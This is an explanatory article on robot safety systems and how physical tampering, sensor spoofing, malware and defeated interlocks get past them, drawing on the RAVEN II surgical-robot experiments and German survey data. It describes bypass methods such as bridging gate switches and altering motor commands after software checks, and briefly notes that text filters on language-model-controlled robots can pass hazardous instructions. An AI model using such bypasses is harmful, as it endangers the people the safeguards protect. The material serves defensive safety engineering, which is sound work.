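# Protecting robot safety systems against physical tampering, sensor spoofing and electromagnetic interference

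## How a robot's safety system works and what it takes for granted

An industrial robot is a programmable arm, usually with six motor-driven joints, that welds, lifts or packs goods. A fast or heavy one can kill a person in its path, so factories fit it with a safety system made up of sensors that detect a person or a fault, logic that responds, and devices that stop the motors. A safety function is any function whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping the arm when a person enters its area. Its safety chain is the path from the sensor through the logic to the device that stops the motor. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that keeps the risk from control system failures below a set level. It provides methods for designing safety chains and estimating how often they fail.

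Engineers developed those methods to handle accidental failures, such as relay contacts welding together, cables chafing and programs hanging. People can also defeat a safety chain on purpose by disabling a guard, feeding a sensor a false signal, disturbing the electronics with electromagnetic fields, rewriting the stored software or connecting directly to a motor. How well the older methods protect against this depends on what engineers assumed when they designed the chain.

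### From light curtain to brake

A light curtain is a pair of posts at the entrance to the robot's area. One post sends a row of infrared beams and the other receives them. When someone walks through, they block at least one beam, and the receiver switches off its output signals. The safety controller, a small computer used only for safety functions, detects the change and stops enabling the drive, the power electronics that feed the motor. The drive then stops producing torque (a hardware function called safe torque off, or STO), and spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints. The arm is then in its safe state, which for most robots means standing still without motor power.

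The safety system has to stop the arm before a person reaches it. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in half a second, so if the system takes half a second to stop the arm, the light curtain must be at least 0.8 metres away from it. Worn brakes lengthen the stopping time, so a curtain at that distance becomes too close.

*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a German handbook on the machine-safety standard ISO 13849, describes a similar chain of light curtain, electronic controller and pneumatic valve. In its account, the chain starts where the safety signal arises and ends at the outputs of the parts that switch the power. The motor is excluded unless an outside force can move the machine after the power is off. Gravity can move a robot arm in this way, so the brakes belong in the chain.

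Designers must also write a specification for each safety function. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by the German statutory accident insurers, it has to state the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time, the operating modes in which the function is active, the behaviour when power fails and the conditions for a restart. Each of these is also something that can be tampered with. For example, a working light curtain doesn't protect anyone if someone has switched the robot into a mode in which the curtain is inactive.

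### Two controllers, two channels

The motion controller computes the arm's path and sends the drives new commands many times a second. Its software is large and frequently changed, and it has no safety function. The safety controller runs a short program that permits or forbids motion. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, recounts that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many specialists preferred hardwired relays for safety, partly because software was easier to modify and changes might introduce new faults. They were worried about mistakes, but the same objection applies to tampering.

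Complete separation means running the two programs on separate hardware. Where a manufacturer combines them to save money, Hauke and colleagues insist that ordinary code must never overwrite a safety variable, and that an ordinary signal must never be combined with a safety signal using a logical OR. With an OR, a "run" from the motion program would cancel a "stop" from the light curtain. The handbook's 2025 edition, *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* by Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, extends the idea to remote maintenance. It allows technicians to reach the machine controller from outside, provided the connection doesn't affect the safety controller.

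Most of the protection within the safety chain comes from duplication. The light curtain has two outputs, each with its own wire, and both carry a voltage while the beams are clear. The arm can run only while that voltage is present, so a broken wire or a pulled plug stops it just as a person interrupting the beams would. If only one wire goes dead, the controller treats the mismatch as a fault and stops the arm. On the output side, relays with mechanically linked contacts let the controller check whether a contact has actually opened.

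A watchdog guards against a program that hangs. The program must send regular pulses to a separate timer circuit, which cuts the power if a pulse doesn't arrive. In a paper-cutting machine that Hauke and colleagues use as an example, a dedicated chip applies a stricter test by checking that the microcontroller runs its program in the right order. Neither kind of watchdog checks whether the program's output reaches the motors unaltered. Researchers exploited that gap on the RAVEN II surgical robot by changing motor commands after the software had checked them.

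The emergency stop is the red button a person presses when they see that something has gone wrong. ISO 13849 treats it as a complement to guards and sensors, never as a replacement, and Hauke and colleagues note that people expect it to work even when someone has defeated the other protections. In the paper-cutting machine, however, the button acts through safety functions that the control system already contains. This is sensible engineering because those functions meet the highest reliability level, but one successful attack on a shared output stage can disable both the button and the light curtain.

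### Putting a number on reliability

Engineers grade a safety function by how often it fails dangerously, meaning in a way that would stop it from working when needed. ISO 13849 has five performance levels (PL), from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions in frequent or continuous use, both scales are based on the average number of dangerous failures per hour, so engineers can match levels on one to levels on the other.

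| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | 4 |

Robots have traditionally been required to meet PL d with "category 3", a structure in which no single fault may disable the safety function. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview from the robot controller maker KEBA, reports that the 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard also accepts SIL 2 with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the revision largely drops this blanket requirement, and its part on complete robot applications now lists a default level for each safety function.

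A worked example shows where such a figure comes from; the inputs are invented. Suppose the light curtain fails dangerously 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour and the safety controller 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ times. The drive has two shut-off channels, each with a dangerous failure rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and a technician tests both once a year (T = 8,760 hours). The robot loses its shut-off only if both channels fail. They can do so separately within the same year, or together from a common cause such as heat or an overvoltage. If β is the share of failures that strike both channels at once, the combined rate is roughly

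((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ.

With β at 2%, the separate failures contribute 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ and the common ones 2 × 10⁻⁸, together about 0.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The total for the chain is (1.6 + 0.1 + 0.3) × 10⁻⁷ = 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is one dangerous failure in 570 years of continuous running, or a 3.5% chance over a 20-year service life. The chain falls in the range for PL d, provided that each part also meets the standard's rules on structure, software and design.

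Doubling the channels has cut the drive's failure rate by a factor of more than thirty, and nearly all of that reduction depends on β. ISO 13849 lets designers assume a β of 2% if their design scores 65 out of 100 points on a checklist of eight measures, including separate cable routes, different technologies in the two channels and protection against overload. Protection against electromagnetic interference earns 25 points, so a design could pass the checklist without it, although other clauses still require immunity. Hauke and colleagues warn that a β of 10% is enough to remove almost all the benefit of redundancy. If β were 100%, the drive would fail as often as a single channel and the whole chain would drop to PL c, even though the components were the same.

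### Random faults and deliberate ones

The calculation assumes that each component fails at a constant rate over 20 years and that failures in different channels are mostly unrelated. These are decent approximations for worn relays and ageing transistors, but neither holds for an attacker. Someone who bridges the two channels of a light curtain does not act at a fixed hourly rate, and targets both channels because the safety function depends on them.

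Even without an attacker, one event can defeat redundancy. Hauke and colleagues describe two standard controllers, possibly of different design, that both fail because of one overvoltage in their shared power supply. In well-tested two-channel systems, they write, the safety function is lost only after three dangerous failures, including one in the test equipment, and they consider it extremely unlikely that this would happen unnoticed. That is true of chance failures, but a person at an open control cabinet can cause all three in one visit.

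Safety messages on a network have the same limit. Designers do not trust the network itself, so they give every message a sequence number, a time stamp and a check value. The standards cap the rate of undetected errors at 1% of the dangerous failures allowed for the function. According to Hauke and colleagues, this calculation starts from a bit error probability of 0.01. It does not cover an attacker who composes a complete message with a correct check value, because such a message contains no bit errors. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes a protocol for safety messages, states that its specification contains nothing to reduce the risk of malicious attacks and assumes that other mechanisms provide the security.

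A rate for attacks is hard to add to the sum. Bishop (2015), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, agreed that the consequences of random and deliberate events can be modelled in the same way, but said their causes differ. The list of random causes hardly changes and their likelihood is fairly steady, while new attacks on the same system keep appearing and their likelihood is variable and hard to quantify. The book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* adds that an intruder can invalidate a safety analysis without touching the safety function, by making a rare hazard frequent. Its example is a chemical reactor that overheats daily when the analysis allowed for once a year. On a robot, the equivalent would be forcing emergency stops all day, which would wear out brakes meant for occasional ones.

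Functional safety still gives some protection against attackers. A cut wire stops the robot whether the cut was accidental or deliberate, and an attacker may need a separate method for each of two channels that are designed differently. This blocks crude sabotage, but an attack is still dangerous if it keeps every signal looking normal while the arm moves, or if it acts beyond the last point the safety system monitors.

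### Routes into the chain

The table sorts the routes by where they enter and how close the attacker must be. "Nearby" means close enough to reach the robot with light, sound or radio waves, without touching it.

| Route | What the attacker does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Disables a gate switch or removes a barrier, so that the chain never receives a request to stop | Hands-on |
| Sensors | Feeds a sensor a physical signal that makes it report something false, or swaps the sensor | Nearby; hands-on for a swap |
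| Interference | Causes unwanted voltages or currents in cables and circuits | Nearby; hands-on if injected through a cable |
| Firmware | Replaces the software stored in a controller, drive or sensor | Remote through a network or update; hands-on through a service port |
| Electronics | Inserts a device, exchanges a component or disturbs a chip while it runs | Hands-on |
| Actuators | Moves a motor or releases a brake without going through the controller that enforces the limits | Hands-on; remote if the drive accepts commands from elsewhere on the network |

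*Impact of security on safety*, Karachristou and Clark's guide to robots that share a workspace with people, uses a similar scale: direct physical access, eavesdropping on radio signals from within 15 metres, active radio interference from within 150 metres, and network access. The distances are planning categories, not measured ranges. Karachristou and Clark consider the person with physical access the hardest to guard against, and their typical example is a disgruntled employee.

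A factory's fence and gatehouse keep most strangers from getting the access described in the "nearby" and "hands-on" rows. Robots in hospitals, shops and streets have no such perimeter. In *SoK*, a review of security research on humanoid robots, the main contrast Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) draw with older industrial systems is that anyone can walk up to the machine. They catalogued 39 attacks but knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid, so the evidence comes mostly from laboratories.

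The same act can also have different motives. An electrician may bridge a gate switch with a wire for a test and forget to remove it, an operator may do it to clear jams without stopping production, and a saboteur may do it to hurt someone. A routine inspection will probably find the electrician's forgotten wire. The operator will refit the wire after every inspection until the work can be done without it. For this reason, DGUV reports, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise the motive for defeating a safety function. The saboteur will try to make the wire look as if it belongs there.

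ISO 13849-1 does not cover IT security and refers the reader to a companion document from the International Electrotechnical Commission, *Safety of machinery* (2024). That document covers intentional malicious acts against machine safety controls, but its scope excludes deliberate changes to wiring, replaced components and physical bypasses.

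## Why software checks can pass while the robot is unsafe

A software check compares a reading or a command with a limit or a model, then allows or blocks the motion. The motion controller and the safety controller both run many of these checks. Even if every check is programmed correctly, the robot can still make a dangerous movement that they all approved. The readings may not match what the arm is doing, the command may change after the check, or the running code may no longer be what the programmers wrote.

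### One speed check, three dangerous motions

Imagine a technician teaching an arm new positions from inside its fence. To protect the technician, the arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and the safety controller applies this rule:

*If the measured speed and the commanded speed are both at most 250, allow the motion. Otherwise, stop.*

The rule is right, and none of the following cases (with invented numbers) depends on a bug in it.

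A software check uses the robot's reported state, which can differ from its true state. The "measured speed" is a number in memory that came from a sensor on the motor shaft, through a cable and a decoding chip. Suppose someone interferes with the sensor so that it reports half the true speed, and the arm then gets a command to move at 200. When the arm reaches 200, the reading is only 100, so the motion controller adds power until the reading is 200. The arm is now moving at 400, but both numbers in the rule are 200. Better code wouldn't help, because the controller has no other information about the speed. A second sensor of a different kind would help, unless someone falsifies both consistently.

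Even if the readings are accurate, an approved command must pass through an operating system, a cable or network, and the drive's processor and power transistors before it reaches the motor. If something along this path changes 200 millimetres per second to 800, the motor receives 800. An unaffected speed sensor will detect the change a moment later and the check will then trigger a stop command, but at that speed the arm moves 8 centimetres in a tenth of a second. Connecting directly to the motor, called actuator bypass, avoids the check completely.

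The check is also code that runs on hardware, and its instructions and its limit of 250 are stored in memory. If someone changes the stored limit to 2,500, the arm can move at 2,000 even though the readings are accurate and nothing alters the command. A well-timed electrical disturbance can have a similar effect by making the processor skip the comparison. An engineer who reviews the source code will find nothing wrong, because the source code is still correct. A second program could verify the first, but someone could change that program too.

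Some newer robots are controlled by a language model, and one of their safeguards may be a filter that looks for harmful text, a check even further from the motor. An instruction with no harmful words can pass this filter and still produce a hazardous movement. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, points out that such a filter doesn't verify whether the resulting action respects the robot's mechanics, hardware or surroundings.

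### The RAVEN II experiment

In 2016 a team at the University of Illinois showed on a real robot what happens when a command changes after software has checked it. The robot, RAVEN II, is used for surgical research and has two cable-driven arms. The surgeon moves hand controls at a console, which sends the desired positions over a network to a Linux computer. Every millisecond, the computer converts the positions into motor torques and sends these through USB interface boards to the motor controllers.

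The software compares a torque command with fixed limits just before the command leaves the computer. In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) put malware on the computer that altered commands after this check. The altered messages kept their normal format, and the interface boards did not verify them, so the boards passed the false values on to the motors.

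The arm jumped a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, and in a few runs the jump broke the robot's cables. Based on surgeons' advice, the team had classed a jump of more than 1 millimetre within one or two milliseconds as unsafe. Such a jump could tear or perforate tissue inside a patient.

Alemzadeh and colleagues assumed that the attacker already had access to the control computer, either through the hospital's network or as an insider. They also used a research robot, chosen partly because its safety mechanisms are typical of surgical robots. A commercial model might have interface electronics that reject altered commands.

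Security specialists call this weakness a gap between time of check and time of use. A program checks a value and uses it later, and someone changes the value in between. In ordinary software, programmers can often close the gap by locking the value or by making the check and the use a single indivisible step. A robot has no such step, because the check happens in a computer and the use is a current in a motor winding some distance away.

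Designers can narrow the gap by moving the check from the computer to the interface board, or by having the computer add a cryptographic code to each command so that the board rejects anything altered in transit. That code doesn't help if the malware changes the command before the computer adds the code. Even a perfect check on the board leaves the motor controller and the motor cable exposed. Alemzadeh and colleagues thought that encryption and remote attestation, in which a device reports what code it is running, might both take too much of a one-millisecond cycle and still leave some of the gap open.

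### Why the watchdog did not prevent the jump

On RAVEN II, the control software sent its watchdog signal through the interface boards to a separate safety processor, which also controlled the brakes. The signal would stop if the software crashed, and the software would also withhold it if its own check found an unsafe command.

The program ran normally during the attack. The malware used only about 2 microseconds of each 1,000-microsecond cycle, so the timing did not reveal it. The check also passed, because the command it examined was harmless. The signal therefore continued while the motors received a different command.

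The robot made an emergency stop, but only after the jump. Alemzadeh and colleagues report that the existing checks could not detect the altered torques until the arm was too far off course for the feedback controller to correct. To prevent the jump, the safety processor would have needed its own information about what was going to the motors.

### Predicting the motion before it happens

The team's answer was a detector that calculates what a command will do before the motors execute it. It takes the torque command *u* and the current state *x* (the positions and speeds of the motors and joints) and estimates the state one time step later:

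x(next) = x + Δt · f(x, u)

Here Δt is one millisecond and *f* stands for the arm's equations of motion, which contain its masses, inertias and motor properties. The detector models only three of the seven joints because those three largely determine the position of the instrument's tip. This simplification speeds up the detector, which takes 0.011 milliseconds on average to make one prediction, about 1% of the control cycle.

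The detector then checks whether the predicted movement is abnormal. The team used 600 fault-free runs to set the thresholds so that only 0.1 to 0.2% of normal values exceeded them. To reduce false alarms, the detector raises an alert only if motor acceleration, motor speed and joint speed all exceed their thresholds. The robot can then hold its last safe position or make an emergency stop.

The team compared the detector with the robot's built-in checks in 3,286 simulated runs. In some runs they altered the surgeon's inputs after the software had received them, and in others they altered the torque commands after the software had checked them.

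| What the attack altered | Method | Accuracy | Dangerous runs detected | False alarms in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's inputs | Built-in checks | 84.6% | 53.3% | 7.7% |
| Surgeon's inputs | Detector | 88.0% | 89.8% | 12.4% |
| Torque commands | Built-in checks | 90.7% | 81.0% | 4.6% |
| Torque commands | Detector | 92.0% | 99.8% | 11.8% |

The paper's detector averaged 90% accuracy, only slightly better than the built-in checks, which averaged about 88%. Its main advantage was that it caught far more of the dangerous runs and caught them before the arm moved, whereas the built-in checks responded afterwards. However, it raised a false alarm in roughly one harmless run in eight. An unnecessary emergency stop during surgery can itself harm the patient, and Alemzadeh and colleagues count an unwanted halt in mid-operation among the possible aims of an attack.

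The detector's predictions also depend on the joint positions that the sensors report, so a false reading gives a false prediction. They rely on a model that the team tuned by hand, whose average error was 1.0 to 1.4 degrees in the two rotating joints. Most importantly, the detector must run where the attacker can't reach it. If it shares a computer with the malware, the malware could disable it or change the command after the detector has approved it.

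Alemzadeh and colleagues recommended putting the safety check as close to the motors as possible. The last processor before the motor controllers is on the interface board, but it is an 8-bit chip with 128 kilobytes of program memory, probably too weak for the calculation. They suggested a separate, trusted hardware module instead. An attacker would then have to compromise hardware, which is harder to reach than the control software.

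### What later work added

Several members of the same group asked whether the surgeon could step in. Li, Alemzadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Surgeon Training in Telerobotic Surgery via a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator*, inserted faults after RAVEN II's safety checks and ran a simulated robot in parallel with the real one. When the two diverged, the surgeon felt a force in the hand controls. Training with this feedback can teach surgeons to recognise a malfunction and limit the damage, but it can't prevent the jump, which the group had already found lasts only a couple of milliseconds.

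There is more time when the dangerous movement is slower. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh, 2019) divided practice tasks into subtasks and gave each its own limits, because a movement can be fine in one step of an operation and dangerous in another. In recordings from RAVEN II and a public database, there was often enough time to correct the robot after it broke a limit and before the harmful event. A follow-up, *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020), infers the current gesture from the surgeon's commands during the operation and checks the robot's motion against it. Such a monitor can flag a movement that any fixed limit would allow, but it still depends on the reported positions.

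Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) examined that dependence in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*. They note that the 2016 detector checks outgoing commands, so it can't detect changes to the position data the robot sends back. They added false data to recordings from a physical RAVEN II at three points: the desired position, the motor torque after the safety checks, and the reported joint position. They then measured how far the instrument tip had to deviate before a detector could reliably tell altered data from clean data, which they defined as ranking the altered sample as more suspicious in 90% of pairs.

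Comparing the desired position with the reported one exposed altered torques at a deviation of 0.53 millimetres. The same comparison detected altered desired positions only at 2.85 millimetres, almost three times the 1 millimetre that Zhang and colleagues take as the clinical tolerance. The arm had followed the false command accurately, so its desired and actual positions agreed except for a brief lag. The more accurately an arm follows commands, the harder it is to detect a false one this way. Comparing torque with motion detected falsified position reports from 0.81 millimetres. These figures do not show how many false alarms a surgical team would have to accept.

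### What a proof of safety establishes

Tests cover only the situations someone tried. A formal proof covers every situation its mathematical model allows, but none outside the model.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a wheeled robot will not hit obstacles if it follows certain rules. Their model combines the controller's decisions with differential equations for the robot's movement, and they carried out the proof in a theorem prover, a program that accepts only valid logical steps. For stationary obstacles, the robot may accelerate only if the distance to the nearest one is greater than

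v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1) · (Aε²/2 + εv).

In this formula, *v* is the current speed, *b* the deceleration the brakes are sure to deliver, *A* the maximum acceleration and *ε* the longest time between decisions. The first term is the braking distance from the current speed. The second adds the distance needed in the worst case, in which the robot accelerates at *A* for the full time *ε* before it can react and then has to brake from the higher speed. With *v* = 1 m/s, *A* = *b* = 1 m/s² and *ε* = 0.05 s, the required distance is just over 0.6 metres.

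The theorem is that a robot that starts at rest and obeys this condition will never touch a stationary obstacle. It holds for all parameter values and for any navigation algorithm that respects the condition, which no number of test drives could show. The result is weaker for moving obstacles. If none of them exceeds an assumed top speed, the robot will be standing still when any collision happens.

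Real sensors and brakes are imperfect, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved versions in which the position, speed or braking force may be wrong by up to a stated amount. The controller compensates by keeping a greater distance. The table shows the results of their formulas for the same robot at a measured speed of 1 m/s near a stationary obstacle.

| Assumption | Required distance |
|---|---|
| Exact readings and full braking | 0.60 m |
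| Position wrong by at most 0.1 m | 0.70 m |
| Speed wrong by at most 0.1 m/s | 0.72 m |
| Brakes deliver at least half their stated deceleration | 1.15 m |
| Speed wrong by at most 1 m/s | 2.20 m |

Designers usually take such bounds from data sheets or measurements, which describe how a sensor behaves when nobody is interfering with it. Suppose they allow for an error of 0.1 m/s, and an attacker makes the sensor report 1 m/s when the robot is moving at 2 m/s. The robot's software then treats 0.72 metres as enough room to stop. Even if the robot brakes immediately at that distance, it will hit the obstacle at 1.6 m/s. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this robot because the speed error of 1 m/s exceeds the stated bound.

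Designers could allow for the larger error, as in the last row, but the robot would then have to stay 2.2 metres away from everything at walking pace, which would make it useless in most buildings. An attacker who can produce an error of 2 m/s would defeat that design too.

Platzer (2019) explains in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a safety proof is about a model and covers the real machine only as far as the model fits it. He gives the example of a file containing a proved model of a bouncing ball. Renaming the file "car" and proving the model again does not make any car safer.

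His group's remedy, ModelPlex, derives monitors from the proved model and runs them on the robot. One kind of monitor checks each of the controller's decisions against the model. Another checks whether the measured motion is possible under the model. If either finds a mismatch, the robot falls back to a safe action such as braking. Mitsch and Platzer's *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that the robot can discard a bad decision before it reaches the actuators, but can detect a departure from the model only through its physical effects.

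A companion tool, VeriPhy, turns the monitors into machine code and proves that every step of the translation is correct. This removes a class of programming and compiler errors, but it does much less against tampering. False sensor readings will pass the monitor's checks if they are consistent with the model. Platzer describes the monitor as sitting between the controller and the actuators, much like the threshold checks on RAVEN II, so it can't prevent a command from being changed after it has been checked. Someone who can overwrite a robot's memory can also overwrite verified code as easily as any other code.

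Researchers have since added the attacker to the model. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2024) uses the same logic as Mitsch and Platzer to describe a system whose sensor readings an attacker can change, and measures how robust the system's safety is to those changes. A designer can use this measure to find which sensors matter most, although the result depends on which attacks the model includes.

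### What software checks are still good for

Software checks are still useful, because most dangerous faults are accidents and the checks also make attacks harder. Using reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, Li and colleagues found an average of about 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 robotic operations since 2007, and they attribute many of them to malfunctions and technical problems. A limit on motor current works the same way whether a bug, a broken part or an attacker makes a command too large.

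Such limits have stopped attacks too. Before the 2016 experiment, Bonaci and colleagues had altered the surgeon's commands as they crossed the network to RAVEN II's software. According to Alemzadeh and colleagues, the safety software detected the resulting excessive motor currents and shut the robot down. To get past the checks, an attacker needed malware on the control computer and enough knowledge of the robot to act while the surgeon was operating it. Even then, small, brief changes to the torque did not affect the arm's position, because the feedback controller corrected them in the following cycles.

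Software can cope with some false readings if its designers plan for them. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who knows everything about the system and falsifies so many sensors that the controller can't determine the system's true state. The paper's method calculates every state compatible with the readings and uses this set to keep the system safe. In the related *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), researchers tested a filter of this kind on a drone and kept it out of forbidden areas while one of its two sensor units was under attack. Such a filter improves on a check that accepts every reading, but it still needs some trustworthy ones. If every sensor reading could be false, any state would be possible and the filter could not approve any motion. The filter's output also has to reach the motors unaltered.

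Software limits on commands protect against accidents and against attackers whose commands must pass through the check, such as someone who alters them on the network. They don't constrain someone who alters commands after the check, however strict the limits are. Alemzadeh and colleagues also note that an attacker needs to study the robot only once to build malware that can then run on other robots of the same type.

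The detection rates also may not hold against a real attacker. They are averages over alterations that researchers chose to cover a range of sizes and durations, whereas an attacker would pick the ones that the detector tends to miss. The small number of known attacks is also weak evidence that attacks are rare, because some may be mistaken for accidents. Chung, Li and colleagues (2019) showed on RAVEN II, in *Smart Malware that Uses Leaked Control Data of Robotic Applications*, that malware can imitate an accidental failure. They expect that an administrator would probably treat such an attack as a breakdown and might restart the robot with the malware still on it.

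Feng and colleagues recommend hardware safeguards in addition to software that monitors the robot as it runs. In the earlier example, a motor and gearbox that physically can't exceed 250 millimetres per second would have protected the technician inside the fence, whether the reading, the command or the stored limit was false. But the arm would also be limited to that speed in normal production, which few factories would accept.

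## Defeated guards and interlock switches

A gate switch is one of the easiest places to give a safety controller a false reading, and people in factories routinely do it. Most do it to clear a jam or watch the machine work, not to hurt anyone, but the robot arm can then run at full speed with its gate open.

### How a gate switch works

Many robot arms work behind a fence whose gate has an interlock, a device that lets the arm run only while the gate is closed. A position switch sits on the fixed frame, and its counterpart sits on the gate. (ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, calls the counterpart an "actuator", although it doesn't drive anything.) In a common mechanical design, the counterpart is a shaped metal tongue. Closing the gate pushes the tongue into a slot in the switch, the contacts close, and the safety controller receives a voltage on both of its channels.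 Opening the gate pulls the tongue out, the voltage disappears, and the controller stops the arm. Other switches detect a magnet or a radio tag without touching it. Some gates also have a lock that holds them shut until the danger has passed.

A tongue-operated interlock switch detects only whether a tongue is in its slot, not whether the gate is closed. Someone can therefore insert a spare tongue and leave the gate open, and the controller will still register it as closed. Redundant contacts don't reveal this, because the spare tongue moves both and the two channels still match. Someone can also bridge the contacts electrically, so that the voltage reaches the controller whatever the switch's position. A fence panel held on by screws often has no switch, so removing it changes no signal.

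Unlike a cut wire, all these methods keep the voltage present. The controller receives a valid "closed" signal and lets the arm run, as programmed.

*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for the German accident insurers, describes 202 machines with defeated safeguards in metalworking firms. Inspectors filled in a questionnaire whenever they found a defeated safeguard or an employee pointed one out. In 126 cases they recorded how the safeguard had been defeated.

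| Method | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gate's own counterpart unscrewed and put in the switch | 40 | 32% |
| Another object used to bridge the switch | 23 | 18% |
| Switch removed from its mounting | 21 | 17% |
| Fixed guard removed | 11 | 9% |
| Spare counterpart put in the switch | 8 | 6% |
| Software changed | 4 | 3% |
| Other | 19 | 15% |

Defeating a safeguard took 12 minutes on average, and in about three quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy anything. About 90% of the defeats were quick to undo, so an operator who hears that an inspector is coming can hide the evidence. Switch manufacturers told Apfeld and colleagues in confidence that they sell considerably more counterparts than switches. The sample probably contains too many visible defeats and too few software changes, which are hard to spot on a factory visit. It also provides little evidence about robots, because the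 data DGUV published with the study list only five robots or robot systems among the 202 machines.

### How common defeated safeguards are

*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published by DGUV in 2024, gives the newest large estimate. Between 2020 and 2022, the insurers' research institute surveyed people who deal with machine safety, asking 16 questions about the companies they work for or supervise. It recruited them through trade fairs, seminars, trade journals and social media. Just under 70% of the 839 participants were safety professionals, and most had over ten years' experience.

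On average, an estimated 27.2% of machines had defeated safeguards. The defeat was temporary on 17.2% of machines, where someone disabled the safeguard for a task and then restored it, and permanent on 10%. Permanent defeats are especially dangerous because they also expose people who don't know about them, such as a cleaner who opens the gate and expects the arm to stop.

The estimates differed by industry. Respondents from wood and metal processing put the share at 39.6%, compared with 22.4% in chemicals and 23.6% in the group that covers energy, textiles, electrical products and media. The estimates also differed by device. Movable guards such as gates had the highest figure, with 45.4% of respondents saying that people defeat them frequently or permanently. The figure was 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for devices such as light barriers and pressure-sensitive mats, which DGUV says people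 generally find less of a hindrance.

When asked which tasks most often lead people to defeat guards or interlocks, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults, 52.1% named setup and adjustment, and 51.1% named repair. All of these tasks require someone to see the machine up close while it moves, which an ordinary interlock prevents.

Managers often know about defeated safeguards: 50.7% of respondents said that a superior had been aware of one, and only 16.9% answered with a clear no. Where superiors tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. They were also twice as likely to report an accident caused by defeating (36.8% against 17.9%). This doesn't prove that tolerance causes defeating, because the same people answered both questions. Company size may also explain part of the link, since tolerance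 and defeating were both more common in small firms.

Tolerating tampering can have legal consequences too. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) describes a fatal accident at a glass-grinding machine from which someone had removed a light barrier. A court sentenced the management to imprisonment and a fine because they had tolerated the removal.

### Why 37% and 27% are not comparable

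Apfeld and colleagues had also surveyed 940 people, mostly inspectors and safety specialists, in 2004. On average, they estimated that just under 37% of protective devices were defeated. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, give the split as 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. The newer figure of 27% is a share of machines rather than devices, so the ten-point difference cannot be read as an improvement.

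Suppose a factory has ten robots with four guards each, and someone has defeated one guard on each of four robots. Then 10% of the guards are defeated, but 40% of the robots have a defeated guard. If machines have similar numbers of guards, the share of machines with a defeated guard can't be lower than the share of guards defeated, so the true improvement could be larger than ten points.

The surveys also differ in the industries they covered. The 2004 survey concentrated on metalworking, and the closest group in the newer one, wood and metal processing, reported defeating on 39.6% of machines. That figure could mean a large fall since 2004 or none, depending on how many guards each machine has. In the newer survey, 57.3% of respondents believed that defeating had declined over the previous decade, and 18.5% believed it had increased.

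Both figures come from surveys rather than counts of machines. The 2004 questionnaire asked what percentage of devices were defeated "in your opinion", and the answers varied widely. For temporary defeats, the mean was 23% and the standard deviation was 20 percentage points. Safety specialists employed by companies gave a total of about 32%, lower than that of the whole group. Participation in the newer survey was voluntary, and people who attend safety seminars may work in better-run companies or may notice more violations. An unweighted average also counts an answer about five machines as much as one about five hundred. Apfeld and colleagues considered a full inspection but rejected it as unworkable, since the metal industry's insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms. The estimates show that defeating is common but are too rough to establish a trend.

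### Coded switches and fixed mountings

A coded switch responds only to a counterpart with the right shape, magnetic pattern or radio code. ISO 14119 defines three coding levels by the number of possible codes.

| Coding level | Available codes |
|---|---|
| Low | 1 to 9 |
| Medium | 10 to 1,000 |
| High | More than 1,000 |

A design with a single code still counts as low-level coding, although any tongue of that model will operate any switch of the same model. Even with nine codes, a factory with 30 gates must have at least four that share a code, so a tongue from one of those gates will operate the switches on the other three. With more than 1,000 codes assigned at random, the chance that any of the other 29 gates' actuators fits a particular gate is below 3%.

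High coding protects against spare parts and improvised objects, but not against someone who unscrews the gate's own counterpart, which has the right code. That was the most common method in the 2006 study, so the mounting matters at least as much as the code. Designers can fasten both parts with screws that can't be undone, or put the switch where nobody can reach it while the gate is open. According to DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, switch makers supply single-use screws with their products, but machine builders usually don't use them.

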